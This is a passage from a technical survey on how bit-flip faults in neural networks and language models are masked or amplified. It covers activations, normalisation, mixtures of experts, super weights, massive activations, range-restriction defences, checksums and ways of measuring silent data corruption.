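Many language models use a smoother function, SiLU, which computes $x/(1+e^{-x})$. Its output never goes below about −0.28, and it turns −10 into about −0.0005, so it shrinks large negative errors to almost nothing.

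Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each patch. For the patch (5, 3, 1, 2), the output is 5, and it stays 5 if an error turns the 3 into 4 or −1,000. If the 5 drops to 0, pooling outputs the 3 instead, so a deviation of 5 becomes a deviation of 2. But if the 3 becomes 1,000, pooling outputs the wrong value and discards the three correct ones.

ReLU and max-pooling remove many errors but let through large positive ones, such as those caused by flipping the top exponent bit of a small positive number.

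### Experts that no token uses

In a mixture of experts, a faulty weight does nothing as long as no token uses the expert that contains it. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini, a dense model (one without separate experts), with Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion parameters. One flipped bit in a weight cost the mixture of experts less accuracy in all four comparisons:

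| Test and stage | Points lost, dense model | Points lost, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, prefill | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| ARC, first token | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ, prefill | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| BoolQ, first token | 0.89 | 0.79 |

With computation faults, the mixture of experts lost more than the dense model during prefill and less at the first token.

Huang and colleagues explain the mixture-of-experts model's advantage under weight faults by saying that only 20–30% of the experts were active in these tests. That alone would have reduced the losses to roughly 20–30% of the dense model's, but they fell only to about half on ARC, and to 64% and 89% on BoolQ. One likely reason for the smaller reduction is that some faults hit attention weights, which every token uses.

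On BoolQ, the advantage was larger during prefill, even though idle experts should help most when the model processes a single token. A long prompt gives each expert many chances to be chosen. If a router picked two of eight experts evenly and independently for each token, the probability that a given expert stayed idle would be 75% for one token, 6% for ten and almost zero for a hundred. Part of the advantage may come from experts that are active but handle only some of the tokens, so their errors start at fewer token positions.

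Sun and colleagues got a different result on ARC. Their mixture of experts was slightly less resilient than a dense Llama model on two multiple-choice tests, including ARC, but more resilient on translation and on answering questions in text. They argue that a multiple-choice answer depends on one pass over the whole prompt, in which a faulty expert can also disturb the choice of experts in later blocks. Longer answers need many further passes, each over a single new token that usually avoids the faulty expert. A fault in an expert that no token uses is masked, but it isn't clear that mixtures of experts are more robust than dense models overall.

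### Errors that shrink

Fixed-point formats often saturate, so any result above the largest representable number becomes that number. In a 16-bit format that Li and colleagues tested, with five bits before the binary point, a wrong sum of 5,000 becomes just under 32. With the two 32-bit formats compared earlier, faults in AlexNet, an early image classifier, changed the top label in about 0.03% of runs when the format had five bits before the point and 7.19% when it had 21. Saturation is probably one reason for the difference.

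Saturation can also damage correct values. AlexNet's first layer normally produces values from about −692 to 663, so a format that stops at 32 would clip those outside its range even without a fault. A low failure rate in such a format therefore doesn't show that the network works well in it.

Rounding removes small errors. In bfloat16, representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so if a fault changes 10.2 to 10.6, adding 300 still gives 310. Occasionally rounding enlarges an error instead. If a fault changes 10.9 to 11.1, adding 300 gives 312 instead of 310.

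Softmax shrinks errors in attention scores that are far below the highest score. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the second gets about 0.005% of the attention. An error that changes the 0 to 2 raises this to only 0.03%, and one that changes it to −1,000 lowers it to zero. If the score becomes 1,000, the second token gets all the attention, but the output is still an average of the value vectors, so a huge score can't produce a huge output. Softmax can also hide faulty queries and keys during training.

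In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared layers followed by softmax or an activation function with layers that aren't. They clipped implausibly large values in every linear layer of the language model GPT-J-6B except one, injected faults into all the layers, and counted wrong answers. The share of runs with wrong answers was 0.29–0.38% when the unprotected layer was the query, key or first MLP layer, and 0.75–1.82% when it was the value, attention output or second MLP layer. Queries and keys go into softmax, and the first MLP layer's output goes into an activation function, while the other three layers have neither step before the next matrix multiplication.

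Sun, Zhu and colleagues attribute the masking of errors in queries and keys to the step that scales down the attention scores. With keys of length 128, this step divides an error by only about 11, so softmax itself seems a likelier reason. They also found that the less critical layers contain more values with magnitudes between 1 and 2. Flipping the top exponent bit turns most of these values into NaN. Their protection replaces each NaN with zero, an advantage that an unprotected model would not have.

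The residual stream can dilute an error without reducing it. Suppose an error vector of length 5 is added to a stream vector of length 50, a relative deviation of 10%. If later blocks add correct contributions until the stream vector has length 500, the relative deviation falls to 1%. The final normalisation then divides the stream by a larger number, so the error changes the logits less. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that the stream vector usually gets longer from layer to layer in the language models they tested. Early errors are therefore diluted more, provided that later blocks still compute roughly the right contributions.

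### When the highest logit stays highest

An error that survives to the logits changes the answer only if another class overtakes the top one. Let $z_a$ be the highest logit and $g$ its lead over the second highest. If every logit changes by less than $g/2$, then for every other class $c$

$$z'_a > z_a - \frac{g}{2} \ge z_c + \frac{g}{2} > z'_c$$

where the primes mark the faulty run. The top class therefore can't change.

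The answer may also stay the same after larger changes, because class $c$ overtakes the top class $a$ only if its logit gains more than $z_a - z_c$ relative to that of $a$. If all the logits rise by 100, for instance, their order stays the same. In the small network traced by hand earlier, the sign flip raised the second logit by 1, more than half the lead of 1.5. Class A still had the highest logit because its own logit didn't change.

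The lead, which is the gap between the two highest logits, equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between their softmax probabilities. If a language model gives its first choice 90% and its second 5%, the lead is 2.9, and every logit can move by up to 1.4 without changing the choice. If the probabilities are 40% and 38%, the limit is only about 0.026. The same error can therefore be harmless at one token and change the next. A long answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the logit errors are below half the lead at every token. This also assumes greedy decoding, because a model that samples tokens at random can pick a different one after any change in the probabilities.

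Researchers disagree on what counts as the same answer. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as silent data corruption, while Sun, Zhu and colleagues count a fault as masked if it changes "There are 5 people" to "The number of people is 5". The two groups' masking rates are therefore not directly comparable, and masking does not establish that a fault is benign.

### The AlexNet measurements of 2017

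Li and colleagues tested whether errors shrink inside a network by injecting faults into the first layer of their four image classifiers, which ran in 64-bit floating point. At the end of each layer, they measured the Euclidean distance between the values in the faulty run and those in the clean run. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, the average distance fell sharply from the first layer to the second, while in NiN and ConvNet it stayed roughly flat.

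AlexNet and CaffeNet have a step that the other two lack, local response normalisation. It divides each value by a number that grows with the size of that value and its neighbours. In AlexNet's original formula, a value $a$ becomes

$$\frac{a}{(2 + 10^{-4} S)^{0.75}}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squares of $a$ and of the values at the same position in a few neighbouring channels. If those neighbours are close to zero, 100 becomes 44, 10,000 becomes 10, and 100 million becomes 0.1. Beyond a certain size, a larger error comes out smaller.

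Faults in the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet, which are followed by local response normalisation, changed the top label much less often than faults in later layers. This agrees with the comparison of average distances across the four networks. That comparison is limited on its own, because the networks also differ in other ways and a few enormous errors can dominate an average distance in 64-bit numbers.

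Li and colleagues also report several percentages for AlexNet that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| 19.38%, 6.20%, 8.28%, 6.08%, 1.63% | Faults in convolutional layers 1 to 5, in float16, that still left a wrong bit at the end of the last layer |
| 84.36% | Faults that, on average, ReLU or pooling removed before the last layer |
| 5.5% | Faults reaching the last layer that, on average, changed the final ranking |

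The five rates in the first row average 8.3%, so about 91.7% of the faults were masked. That fits the 84.36% figure for ReLU and pooling only if something else, such as rounding, masked the other 7.3%. Li and colleagues don't say whether it did.

A rough calculation supports this reading. If 8.3% of faults reach the last layer and 5.5% of those change the ranking, about 0.46% of all faults change the answer. If 15.64% reached the last layer (everything that ReLU and pooling didn't remove), about 0.86% would change the answer. In a 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues give the rate for AlexNet in float16 as 0.32%, which is closer to 0.46%. They don't repeat the 84.36% figure there.

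Counting wrong bits can mislead. For example, faults in the first layer were the most likely to leave a wrong bit at the end but among the least likely to change the label. The retrospective also lists later studies of image networks, in which 0.09% to 1.04% of injected errors reached the output. The studies used different fault models, but all found that the networks masked most errors.

### What normalisation does to a large error

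The success of local response normalisation doesn't carry over directly to language models, which normalise a token's whole vector at once. Take a vector with 4,096 entries of size 1 and let an error change one of them. The table shows the result of dividing by the root mean square (RMS), leaving out the learned scale factors:

| Wrong entry before | Wrong entry after | Every other entry after |
|---|---|---|
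| 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 0.0064 |

Without the error, all 4,096 entries of the vector would stay at 1 after RMS normalisation. Normalisation hardly changes a moderate error. It limits a very large one to at most 64, the square root of 4,096, but it also shrinks the correct entries almost to zero, which erases nearly all the information the vector held about the token.

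After normalisation, the relative L2 deviation is 1.4, about what two unrelated vectors of equal length would give. Because the deviation was 156 before normalisation, someone reading the trace could easily mistake the drop for successful masking.

The 10,000 also stays in the residual stream, because the block normalises only a copy of the stream. The next block does the same and gets nearly the same useless vector. In early tests with very large activations, Finlayson and colleagues found that some models' blocks tended towards $f(x) = x + c$, where $c$ is a constant. Such a block passes the large value on and adds the same $c$ whatever the rest of the vector contains.

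Even larger errors can disappear from the normalised copy. Common software squares the entries in float32, and the square of any number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is too large for that format. A flip of the top exponent bit in bfloat16 can easily produce a number that large. The root mean square then becomes infinite, and dividing by it turns every finite entry into zero, which erases the correct values along with the error.

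These limits affect how to read the evidence that normalisation masks errors. In Sun and colleagues' example, normalisation seemed to mask an error in one token's row. The evidence is a heat map of the sizes of the values, which shows that the extreme values are gone but not that the correct ones have returned. The model may still give the right answer, because the error at first affects only that token.

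Chai and colleagues found that errors in the output of a normalisation layer made the model's output wrong in less than 2% of cases, compared with 3–6% for attention and MLP layers. The matrix that produces the logits was the most vulnerable part, at over 18% in one model. The normalisation result measures the effect of errors that start in the layer's output, so it doesn't show whether the layer removes errors that come in. The figure is probably low because only one attention or MLP layer reads that output directly, while the residual stream carries the correct values past it.

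RMS normalisation can't mask sign flips, although Chai and colleagues also suggest that normalisation often does. Flipping an entry's sign doesn't change its square, so the root mean square stays the same and the entry keeps its wrong sign. Sign flips probably do little harm because they change a value by only twice its size.

### Faults in early and late blocks

If later steps mask errors, early faults should do less harm than late ones. Huang and colleagues tested this by flipping the same bit at the same place in one block at a time while the model computed its first output token. In all three of their models, accuracy was stable for faults in early and middle blocks and dropped in the last three or four. These are the results for Phi-3.5-mini on ARC:

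| Location of the fault | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 85.20 | – |
| First 29 blocks | 81.26–82.21 | 3.0–3.9 |
| Last three blocks | 80.16–80.39 | 4.8–5.0 |

With faults in the early blocks, accuracy was stable but well below the clean score. An early fault reduced accuracy roughly 60–80% as much as a late one, so the later blocks masked only a small part of the damage.

Chai and colleagues found other patterns. In Llama 3.2-3B, the first layer was by far the most vulnerable, with an error rate of almost 30%, which fell quickly in later layers. The larger of their two GPT-2 models had vulnerable layers at the start and in the middle, and each of the two Qwen3 models had one in the second half. They injected 5,000 random faults per model, or fewer than 200 per layer in the larger models, so some of the smaller peaks in error rate may be due to chance. They also injected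 faults into GPU instructions and counted changed tokens, while Huang and colleagues changed activations and counted wrong answers. The rule that late blocks are the most sensitive may therefore hold only for certain faults and tests.

### Whether blocks correct themselves

Huang and colleagues conclude from their results that transformer blocks correct errors, and that too few blocks follow the last ones to correct errors that arise there. But in Phi-3.5-mini, the harm from a fault in block 1, which has 31 blocks after it, differed by at most one point from the harm from a fault in block 28, which has four. If every block corrected a little, the fault in block 1 should have done much less harm. The results fit better with some errors fading within a few blocks and the rest never fading.

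The correction has been attributed to nonlinear functions and residual connections, but a residual connection by itself only copies the error forward. A later block has to add roughly the opposite of the error to remove it from the residual stream.

There is good evidence that blocks do something like this for small errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, slightly rotated the residual stream vector early in a language model, keeping its length the same, and measured the change in the second-to-last layer. In each of six models, the change stayed small up to a certain angle and then grew quickly. Earlier studies had found that this resistance is stronger when there are more layers between the perturbation and the measurement.

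Resistance was slightly weaker to rotations towards a meaningful direction, such as male versus female. An equal mixture of two such directions needed about a 5% larger push for the same effect, according to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's fitted curve. A bit flip changes one coordinate, which usually doesn't match a single meaning, so the model may resist it somewhat better.

Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial vectors that had the same average and spread as real vectors. At many layers, the block's contribution pointed against the artificial vector and made it shorter, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. After several layers, the vector's length was changing at nearly the normal rate. They interpret this as the model moving unusual vectors towards the regions where vectors from real text lie.

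Neither experiment tested the kind of error that does the most damage. In the example with 4,096 ones, changing one entry to 10 rotates the vector by 8°, while 100 rotates it by about 56° and 10,000 by 89°. The vector's length also matters, because a block that makes contributions of ordinary size can't cancel 10,000. Self-correction is therefore plausible for small errors, but these rarely change the answer anyway. It probably does little against flips of the top exponent bit, which seem to cause nearly all the measured loss in Phi-3.5-mini.

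A block can also move a vector towards the wrong normal region. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one region for refusing a request and another for complying. Pushing a single token's vector into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request. A fault that pushed a vector into the wrong region could leave later activations looking normal and the text fluent, even though the answer would be wrong.

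## How a wrong value is amplified

Some errors are amplified, meaning they grow in size or in effect. An error grows in size when a later deviation is larger than an earlier one. It grows in effect when a small deviation changes a choice inside the network, such as which expert to use, and the new choice does more damage than the deviation alone would have.

An error is amplified when later steps make it larger. This is different from spread, which is the number of values that are wrong. If an error of 1 passes through 4,096 weights of 0.01, it becomes 4,096 errors of 0.01 with a combined Euclidean length of 0.64, so it has spread but shrunk. Amplification is also different from the size of the original error. A flip that turns 0.5 into 10³⁸ can do great harm even if every later step makes the error smaller.

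### Large weights

A matrix multiplication enlarges an error in one input if the weights that multiply that input are large. If those weights form a vector with a Euclidean norm of 3, the error triples in size.

The correct values pass through the same matrix, so they may grow as well. Suppose that the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the layer has $m$ outputs. For a correct input $x$ and a deviation $\delta$, the average squared lengths after the multiplication are

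$$\mathbb{E}\lVert xW \rVert^2 = m\sigma^2 \lVert x \rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert \delta W \rVert^2 = m\sigma^2 \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

With random weights, the L2 norms of the error and the correct values grow by the same factor, so the relative L2 deviation stays about the same regardless of the number of outputs. Trained weights aren't random, so the error can grow by a larger factor than the correct values if the faulty input has unusually large weights.

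### NaN and infinity

Almost any arithmetic with a NaN gives another NaN, even multiplication by zero. Infinity spreads slightly less readily, because dividing a finite number by infinity gives zero. But infinity times zero, infinity minus infinity and infinity divided by infinity all give NaN.

If one entry of a token's residual stream becomes NaN, normalisation and attention spread it to later tokens like any other error, but a NaN can't shrink as it spreads. Softmax divides by the sum of all the scores' exponentials, so a single NaN score makes every attention weight in that softmax NaN. By the end of the block, the faulty token and every token after it contain only NaNs.

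A finite error can start the same chain. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Multiplying that by a weight of 2 gives 65,536, which is above the format's limit, so the chip stores it as infinity. Softmax code usually starts by subtracting the highest score from every score. If the highest score is infinite, subtracting it from itself gives infinity minus infinity.

NaNs are easy to detect and often to repair. Sun, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with zeros and found that language models usually still answered correctly, because the residual stream carries earlier information past the damaged layer. The replacement worked at any protected layer before the next residual addition. Extreme finite values were harder to repair and had to be corrected right after the layer where they arose.

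### Attention scores and expert choices

Softmax exponentiates each attention score, so adding $\Delta$ to one score multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by $e^{\Delta}$. If 1,000 tokens have equal scores, each gets 0.1% of the attention. Adding 10 to one score raises that token's share to about 96%.

An error in a query can easily cause a large change in an attention score. With keys of length 128, an error of 100 in one query entry, multiplied by a key entry of 2 and divided by $\sqrt{128}$, changes the score by nearly 18. The attention output stays within the normal range but loses almost all the information it should have contained from the other tokens.

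The choice of experts can change even more abruptly. Suppose a router picks the two experts with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 2.00, 1.51 and 1.50. An error that raises the third score by 0.02 replaces the second expert with the third. However small the error, the resulting change in the output depends on how much the two experts differ. When their scores are this close, either expert may work reasonably well, so many of these swaps are probably harmless.

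Huang and colleagues report that a single error in the router can severely reduce accuracy, but they consider such faults rare because the router has less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. However, an error from an earlier layer can also change the router's input, so wrong routing choices may be more common than the router's size suggests.

### Super weights

A few weights matter far more than the rest. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the damage from setting a single weight of Llama-7B to zero with the damage from removing 7,000 of the largest other weights. It measures the damage by accuracy on seven tasks and by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among (lower is better).

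| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| 7,000 large weights set to zero | 69.22 | 6.08 |
| One super weight set to zero | 35.14 | 1,211.11 |

The super weight is in down_proj, the matrix that shortens the vector at the end of an MLP, in an early block. It multiplies an input that is already large and produces an enormous activation, which the residual stream carries through the rest of the model. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight, this activation shrank by 75% and the model began to favour common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely word was "the", at 9.0%.

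Yu and colleagues also restored the large activation where it first appears while leaving the weight at zero. Accuracy rose to about 50, recovering roughly 43% of the loss. More than half of the damage must therefore reach the output by other routes, probably through the same channel at other tokens.

Yu and colleagues found no more than three super weights in most of the models they examined, and no more than six in any. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) checked whether the same weights matter for every input. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples. Setting the super weights that Yu and colleagues listed for this model to zero multiplied its perplexity by 3,663. In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose by a factor of about 4,400, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test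 fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss much of the damage to a model's ability to write text.

Subramanian and colleagues set the largest weights in five other models to zero, saw no measurable effect, and concluded that super weights aren't universal. But they chose these weights by size alone, while Yu and colleagues look for a spike in both the input and the output of down_proj. The result shows that a large weight isn't necessarily a super weight, but it doesn't establish whether those five models have super weights.

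Mixtures of experts seem less dependent on single weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for spikes in several of them and set the suspected weights to zero. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. Its super weights were in the three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as essential to the model. A mixture of experts usually benefits from the fact that a fault in an idle expert does nothing, but this doesn't help if the fault hits an expert the whole model depends on.

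These experiments suggest an exception to the rule that bit flips which shrink a number do little harm, although none of them flipped bits. In float16, flipping the second-highest exponent bit of a weight between about 0.008 and 2 divides it by 256. For a super weight, that would be almost the same as setting it to zero.

Random hardware faults will almost never hit a super weight. Llama-7B has 6.7 billion weights, so 10,000 random weight faults would have about a 1 in 670,000 chance of including its super weight. Experimenters therefore learn almost nothing about super weights from fault injection unless they target them. Super weights matter more for deliberate attacks, because the attacker chooses which bit to change.

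### Massive activations

The spikes that super weights produce are massive activations, which occur in healthy language models. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these activations often exceed typical ones by several orders of magnitude and appear only in intermediate layers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that they occupy fixed positions in the vector and occur mainly at the first token or at punctuation-like separators.

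Researchers are still studying how massive activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. It proposes instead that certain columns of weights already have the shape of the spike and pass that shape on to the output.

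The function of massive activations is clearer. Normalisation turns a token with a massive activation into a nearly constant vector, much as in the earlier example with one entry of 10,000. Other tokens can then direct surplus attention to that token while taking in little information. This pattern is called an attention sink.

A fault can therefore do harm by removing a large value as well as by creating one. A fault that creates a huge value at an ordinary token might also make that token resemble a sink and draw attention away from useful tokens, but none of these studies tested this.

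### Values outside the normal range

In 2017, Li and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest values in each layer of their image classifiers during fault-free runs. In AlexNet with float16 numbers, 80% of the wrong values that led to silent data corruption (SDC) lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones.

One error detector uses this difference. An engineer runs the network on representative inputs, records the range of each layer's output values, and widens each range by 10% to reduce false alarms. In later runs, the detector raises an alarm if an output value falls outside the layer's range. The host computer can check one layer's output while the accelerator works on the next layer.

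The paper's introduction reports that the detector had 97.84% precision and 92.08% recall (the share of SDC-causing faults it caught) for selected networks and number formats. The evaluation section reports averages of 90.21% precision and 92.5% recall, which the authors' 2025 retrospective repeats. The tests left out ConvNet and two narrow fixed-point formats, in which harmful errors often stay within the normal range.

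The precision figure is easy to misread. Precision usually means the share of alarms that are justified, but Li and colleagues define it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{harmless faults that raised an alarm}}{\text{all injected faults}}$$

By this definition of precision, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 faults cause SDC. The detector catches about 93 of them but also raises around 979 alarms for harmless faults, so only about 9% of its alarms are justified, far fewer than a reader would expect from "90% precision". That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick recomputation.

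### Range restriction in language models

Later methods correct out-of-range values instead of raising an alarm. Ranger, which some of the same researchers developed, limits the outputs of activation functions to their normal range. According to the retrospective, it made eight networks 3 to 50 times as resilient with no loss of accuracy.

The method works less well on language models. Sun, Zhu and colleagues compared Ranger, two methods designed for image transformers, and their own FT2 on seven language models:

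| Method | Where it restricts values | Average SDC rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Activation functions | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | Some attention layers | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | Outputs of attention and MLPs | 0.81% |
| FT2 | All layers identified as critical | 0.25% |

FT2 reduced the SDC rate by 92.92% compared with no protection, and increased running time by 3.42% on average. Sun, Zhu and colleagues had to write their own versions of the other methods, two of which have no public code, so the differences between FT2 and those methods may partly reflect how well these versions match the originals.

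Choosing the limits is harder for language models. Recording ranges on a fifth of the training data took up to 217.5 hours on one GPU. Limits taken from a different dataset made 1.09–1.81% of answers wrong even without a fault, similar to the effect of random single-bit flips in an unprotected model. Since most runs have no fault, using those limits would do more harm than good.

FT2 avoids this by recording the range of each layer's output values while the model generates the first token, then doubling those limits and applying them to the rest of the answer. Because massive activations are part of normal operation, FT2 replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit instead of zero. Massive activations also make the range check less sensitive. In Vicuna-7B, most outputs of one down_proj layer were close to zero, but a few were in the thousands. A limit wide enough to allow these values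 would also allow an error of 1,000 at an ordinary token.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to memory. It divides the possible values into a few ranges and uses the memory's error-correcting bits to protect only the range of each value. If a fault moves a number into another range, the memory replaces it with a typical value from the correct range. This lets 16 check bits cope with up to 64 corrupted bits in a 256-bit block. In tests with simulated memory faults, unprotected Llama models began to fail when about one bit in ten billion was wrong. With RangeGuard, they stayed close to their normal accuracy until the rate was at least a thousand times higher. Like ordinary error-correcting memory, RangeGuard doesn't catch errors in computation.

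Ko and colleagues also found that the Llama models lost accuracy at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than the image classifier ResNet-50 did. They suggest that attention amplifies outliers and residual connections preserve them. But Llama-3.1-8B has about 300 times as many weights as ResNet-50, so the same error rate gives it about 300 times as many wrong weights. The number of faults alone could explain most of the gap.

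A narrower number format also restricts values. Huang and colleagues switched Phi's down_proj layers from float16 to 8-bit integers. This raised accuracy on ARC from 81.76 to 83.01 with a fault at the first token, but lowered it from 85.20 to 84.39 without a fault. By these figures, the switch raises average accuracy only if a fault affects more than about 39% of runs.

### Why down_proj is fragile

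Huang and colleagues also injected faults into one submodule at a time in the last transformer block, while the model computed its first output token. Faults in down_proj did the most damage in all three models. These are the BoolQ scores:

| Model | No fault | Fault in down_proj | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.00 | 76.78 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 82.13 | 72.13 | 10.0 |
| Gemma | 85.01 | 74.58 | 10.4 |

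The most resilient submodule was gate_up_proj, which expands the vector at the start of the MLP, from 3,072 entries to 16,384 in Phi. Huang and colleagues conclude that expanding the dimension weakens errors by averaging them out, while reducing the dimension strengthens errors by concentrating them.

The order of operations doesn't fit this explanation. The injector corrupts a submodule's output after its matrix multiplication has finished, so an error in gate_up_proj enters after the expansion, and the next matrix, down_proj, reduces the dimension. An error in down_proj enters after that reduction, and the next matrix expands the vector to about 32,000 logits. If expansion weakened errors and reduction strengthened them, down_proj should have been the more resilient of the two. The calculation for random weights also showed that the number of outputs doesn't by itself change the relative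 size of an error.

Dimension may still have a small effect. If all entries are of similar size, the same error in one entry causes a relative L2 deviation about 2.3 times smaller in a vector of 16,384 entries than in one of 3,072, because one entry is a smaller share of the longer vector. This difference is modest compared with the effect of flipping float16's top exponent bit, which can multiply a value by 65,536.

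The path from the fault to the output is a better explanation. Half of gate_up_proj's outputs are gate values $g$ and half are up values $u$. The MLP multiplies $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ by $u$, entry by entry, and down_proj maps the result back to the residual stream. An error of $\delta$ changes the residual stream by

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{in down\_proj:} \quad & \delta \text{ in one entry} \\
\text{in } u_k\text{:} \quad & \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k)\,\delta\,w_k \\
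\text{in } g_k\text{:} \quad & \left[\mathrm{SiLU}(g_k+\delta)-\mathrm{SiLU}(g_k)\right]u_k\,w_k
\end{aligned}
$$

where $w_k$ is the vector of down_proj weights that multiply entry $k$. If $g_k$ is −3, then $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_k)$ is about −0.14, so an error in $u_k$ shrinks to a seventh before it reaches $w_k$. If an error makes $g_k$ hugely negative, SiLU turns it into almost zero. An error in down_proj's output enters the residual stream at full size, and in the last block only the final normalisation and the logit matrix come after it.

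The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because gate_up_proj and down_proj differ in both dimension and path. The attention output projection would make a useful comparison, since it also writes directly to the residual stream but keeps the dimension the same.

The FT2 experiments offer some evidence. The query, key and value layers of GPT-J-6B have the same dimensions, but only the value layer was critical, and it is the only one of the three not followed by softmax. Sun, Zhu and colleagues also class up_proj as critical and gate_proj as not critical, although both expand the vector by the same amount. They say MaxiMals did poorly on Llama2-7B and two Qwen2 models because it doesn't protect up_proj. This part of the evidence is weaker because they don't mention a similar problem with Vicuna-7B, which has the same architecture as Llama2-7B.

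### Selective checksums

Huang and colleagues use their result to decide which matrix multiplications to check. For $Y = AW$, let $\mathbf{1}^T A$ be the row of column sums of $A$. Then

$$(\mathbf{1}^T A)\,W = \mathbf{1}^T (AW) = \mathbf{1}^T Y$$

so multiplying the column sums of $A$ by $W$ must give the column sums of $Y$. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

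The column sums of the first matrix are (4, 6), and multiplying them by the second matrix gives (62, 72), which are also the column sums of the result. If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the result's sums become (62, 80), and the mismatch reveals an error in the second column. In floating point, the check has to allow for small rounding differences.

Checking every multiplication would add many memory accesses and require changes to many GPU programs. Huang and colleagues therefore check only layers that keep or reduce the dimension, such as down_proj and the attention output projection. This removed between 80.04% and 90.31% of the accuracy loss from faults, depending on the model and task. The checked layers account for 30.56% of the matrix-multiplication work in Phi, 30.57% in DeepSeek and 32.14% in Gemma.

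These percentages compare numbers of arithmetic operations, so they don't show how much slower the model becomes. Phi's percentage follows from its matrix sizes and leaves out the matrix that produces the logits. That matrix was the most vulnerable part in Chai and colleagues' experiments.

The good coverage doesn't confirm the dimension theory either, because down_proj and the attention output projection also write directly to the residual stream. In models with a separate up_proj, the dimension rule would leave that layer unchecked, while FT2's rule would include it.

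The checksum also tests only whether the chip correctly multiplied the numbers it received. If an earlier fault has corrupted $A$, both sides of the identity use the same wrong values and still agree. The same happens with a corrupted weight, unless the software checks the weight against a checksum computed before the fault.

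## When a wrong value becomes a wrong answer or action

An error that reaches the output doesn't always cause a failure. Whether it counts as a failure depends on how the experimenter compares the faulty output with a correct one, and two sensible tests can give different results for the same fault.

### Four tests for an image classifier

A classifier produces a ranked list of labels, usually with a confidence score for each, so a bit-by-bit comparison of outputs is too strict. Li and colleagues therefore defined four kinds of silent data corruption (SDC) for their 2017 experiments:

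| Name | A fault counts if, compared with the clean run, |
|---|---|
| SDC-1 | the top label is different |
| SDC-5 | the new top label was not among the top five |
| SDC-10% | the top label's confidence score differs by more than 10% |
| SDC-20% | the top label's confidence score differs by more than 20% |

In the two-class network traced by hand earlier, the sign flip lowered the confidence in class A from 82% to 62%. That is a relative fall of 24%, so the fault counts as SDC-10% and SDC-20% but not SDC-1. The exponent flip made class B the top label, so it counts as SDC-1. No fault in that network could count as SDC-5, because both labels are always in the top five.

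AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN choose among 1,000 labels. For each network and number format, the tests gave almost the same failure rate. Only SDC-1 and SDC-5 apply to NiN because it has no confidence scores. When a fault changes the top label, the new one can come from anywhere in the list. If every other label were equally likely, the new one would be among the clean run's top five in 4 of 999 cases, or 0.4%. Its score would also probably differ from the old top score by more than 20%.

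ConvNet has only 10 labels, so the same calculation gives 4 in 9, or 44%. Many faults that count as SDC-1 in ConvNet therefore don't count as SDC-5. Li and colleagues found a low rate for SDC-5 in this network and high rates for SDC-10% and SDC-20%, because the confidence scores change more easily when there are few labels. A failure rate for ConvNet is hard to interpret unless the test is named.

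None of the four tests measures how serious an error is. Mistaking a truck for a bird and mistaking it for a van both count as SDC-1, though a self-driving car would probably brake for a van and might not brake for a bird. A fault that corrects the network's mistake also counts, because the tests compare the faulty run's output with the clean run's output, not with the true label.

### Tests for text and code

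Experimenters can judge a language model's output in even more ways. They can check whether every token matches the clean run, whether the final answer is correct, how similar the text is to a reference, or whether a generated program works.

Sun and colleagues showed how far these tests can diverge by flipping two bits in the router of a mixture-of-experts model translating German into English. The flips changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced at least one different token. About 37% of all runs would therefore fail an exact match. But the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, fell by only 2.1%.

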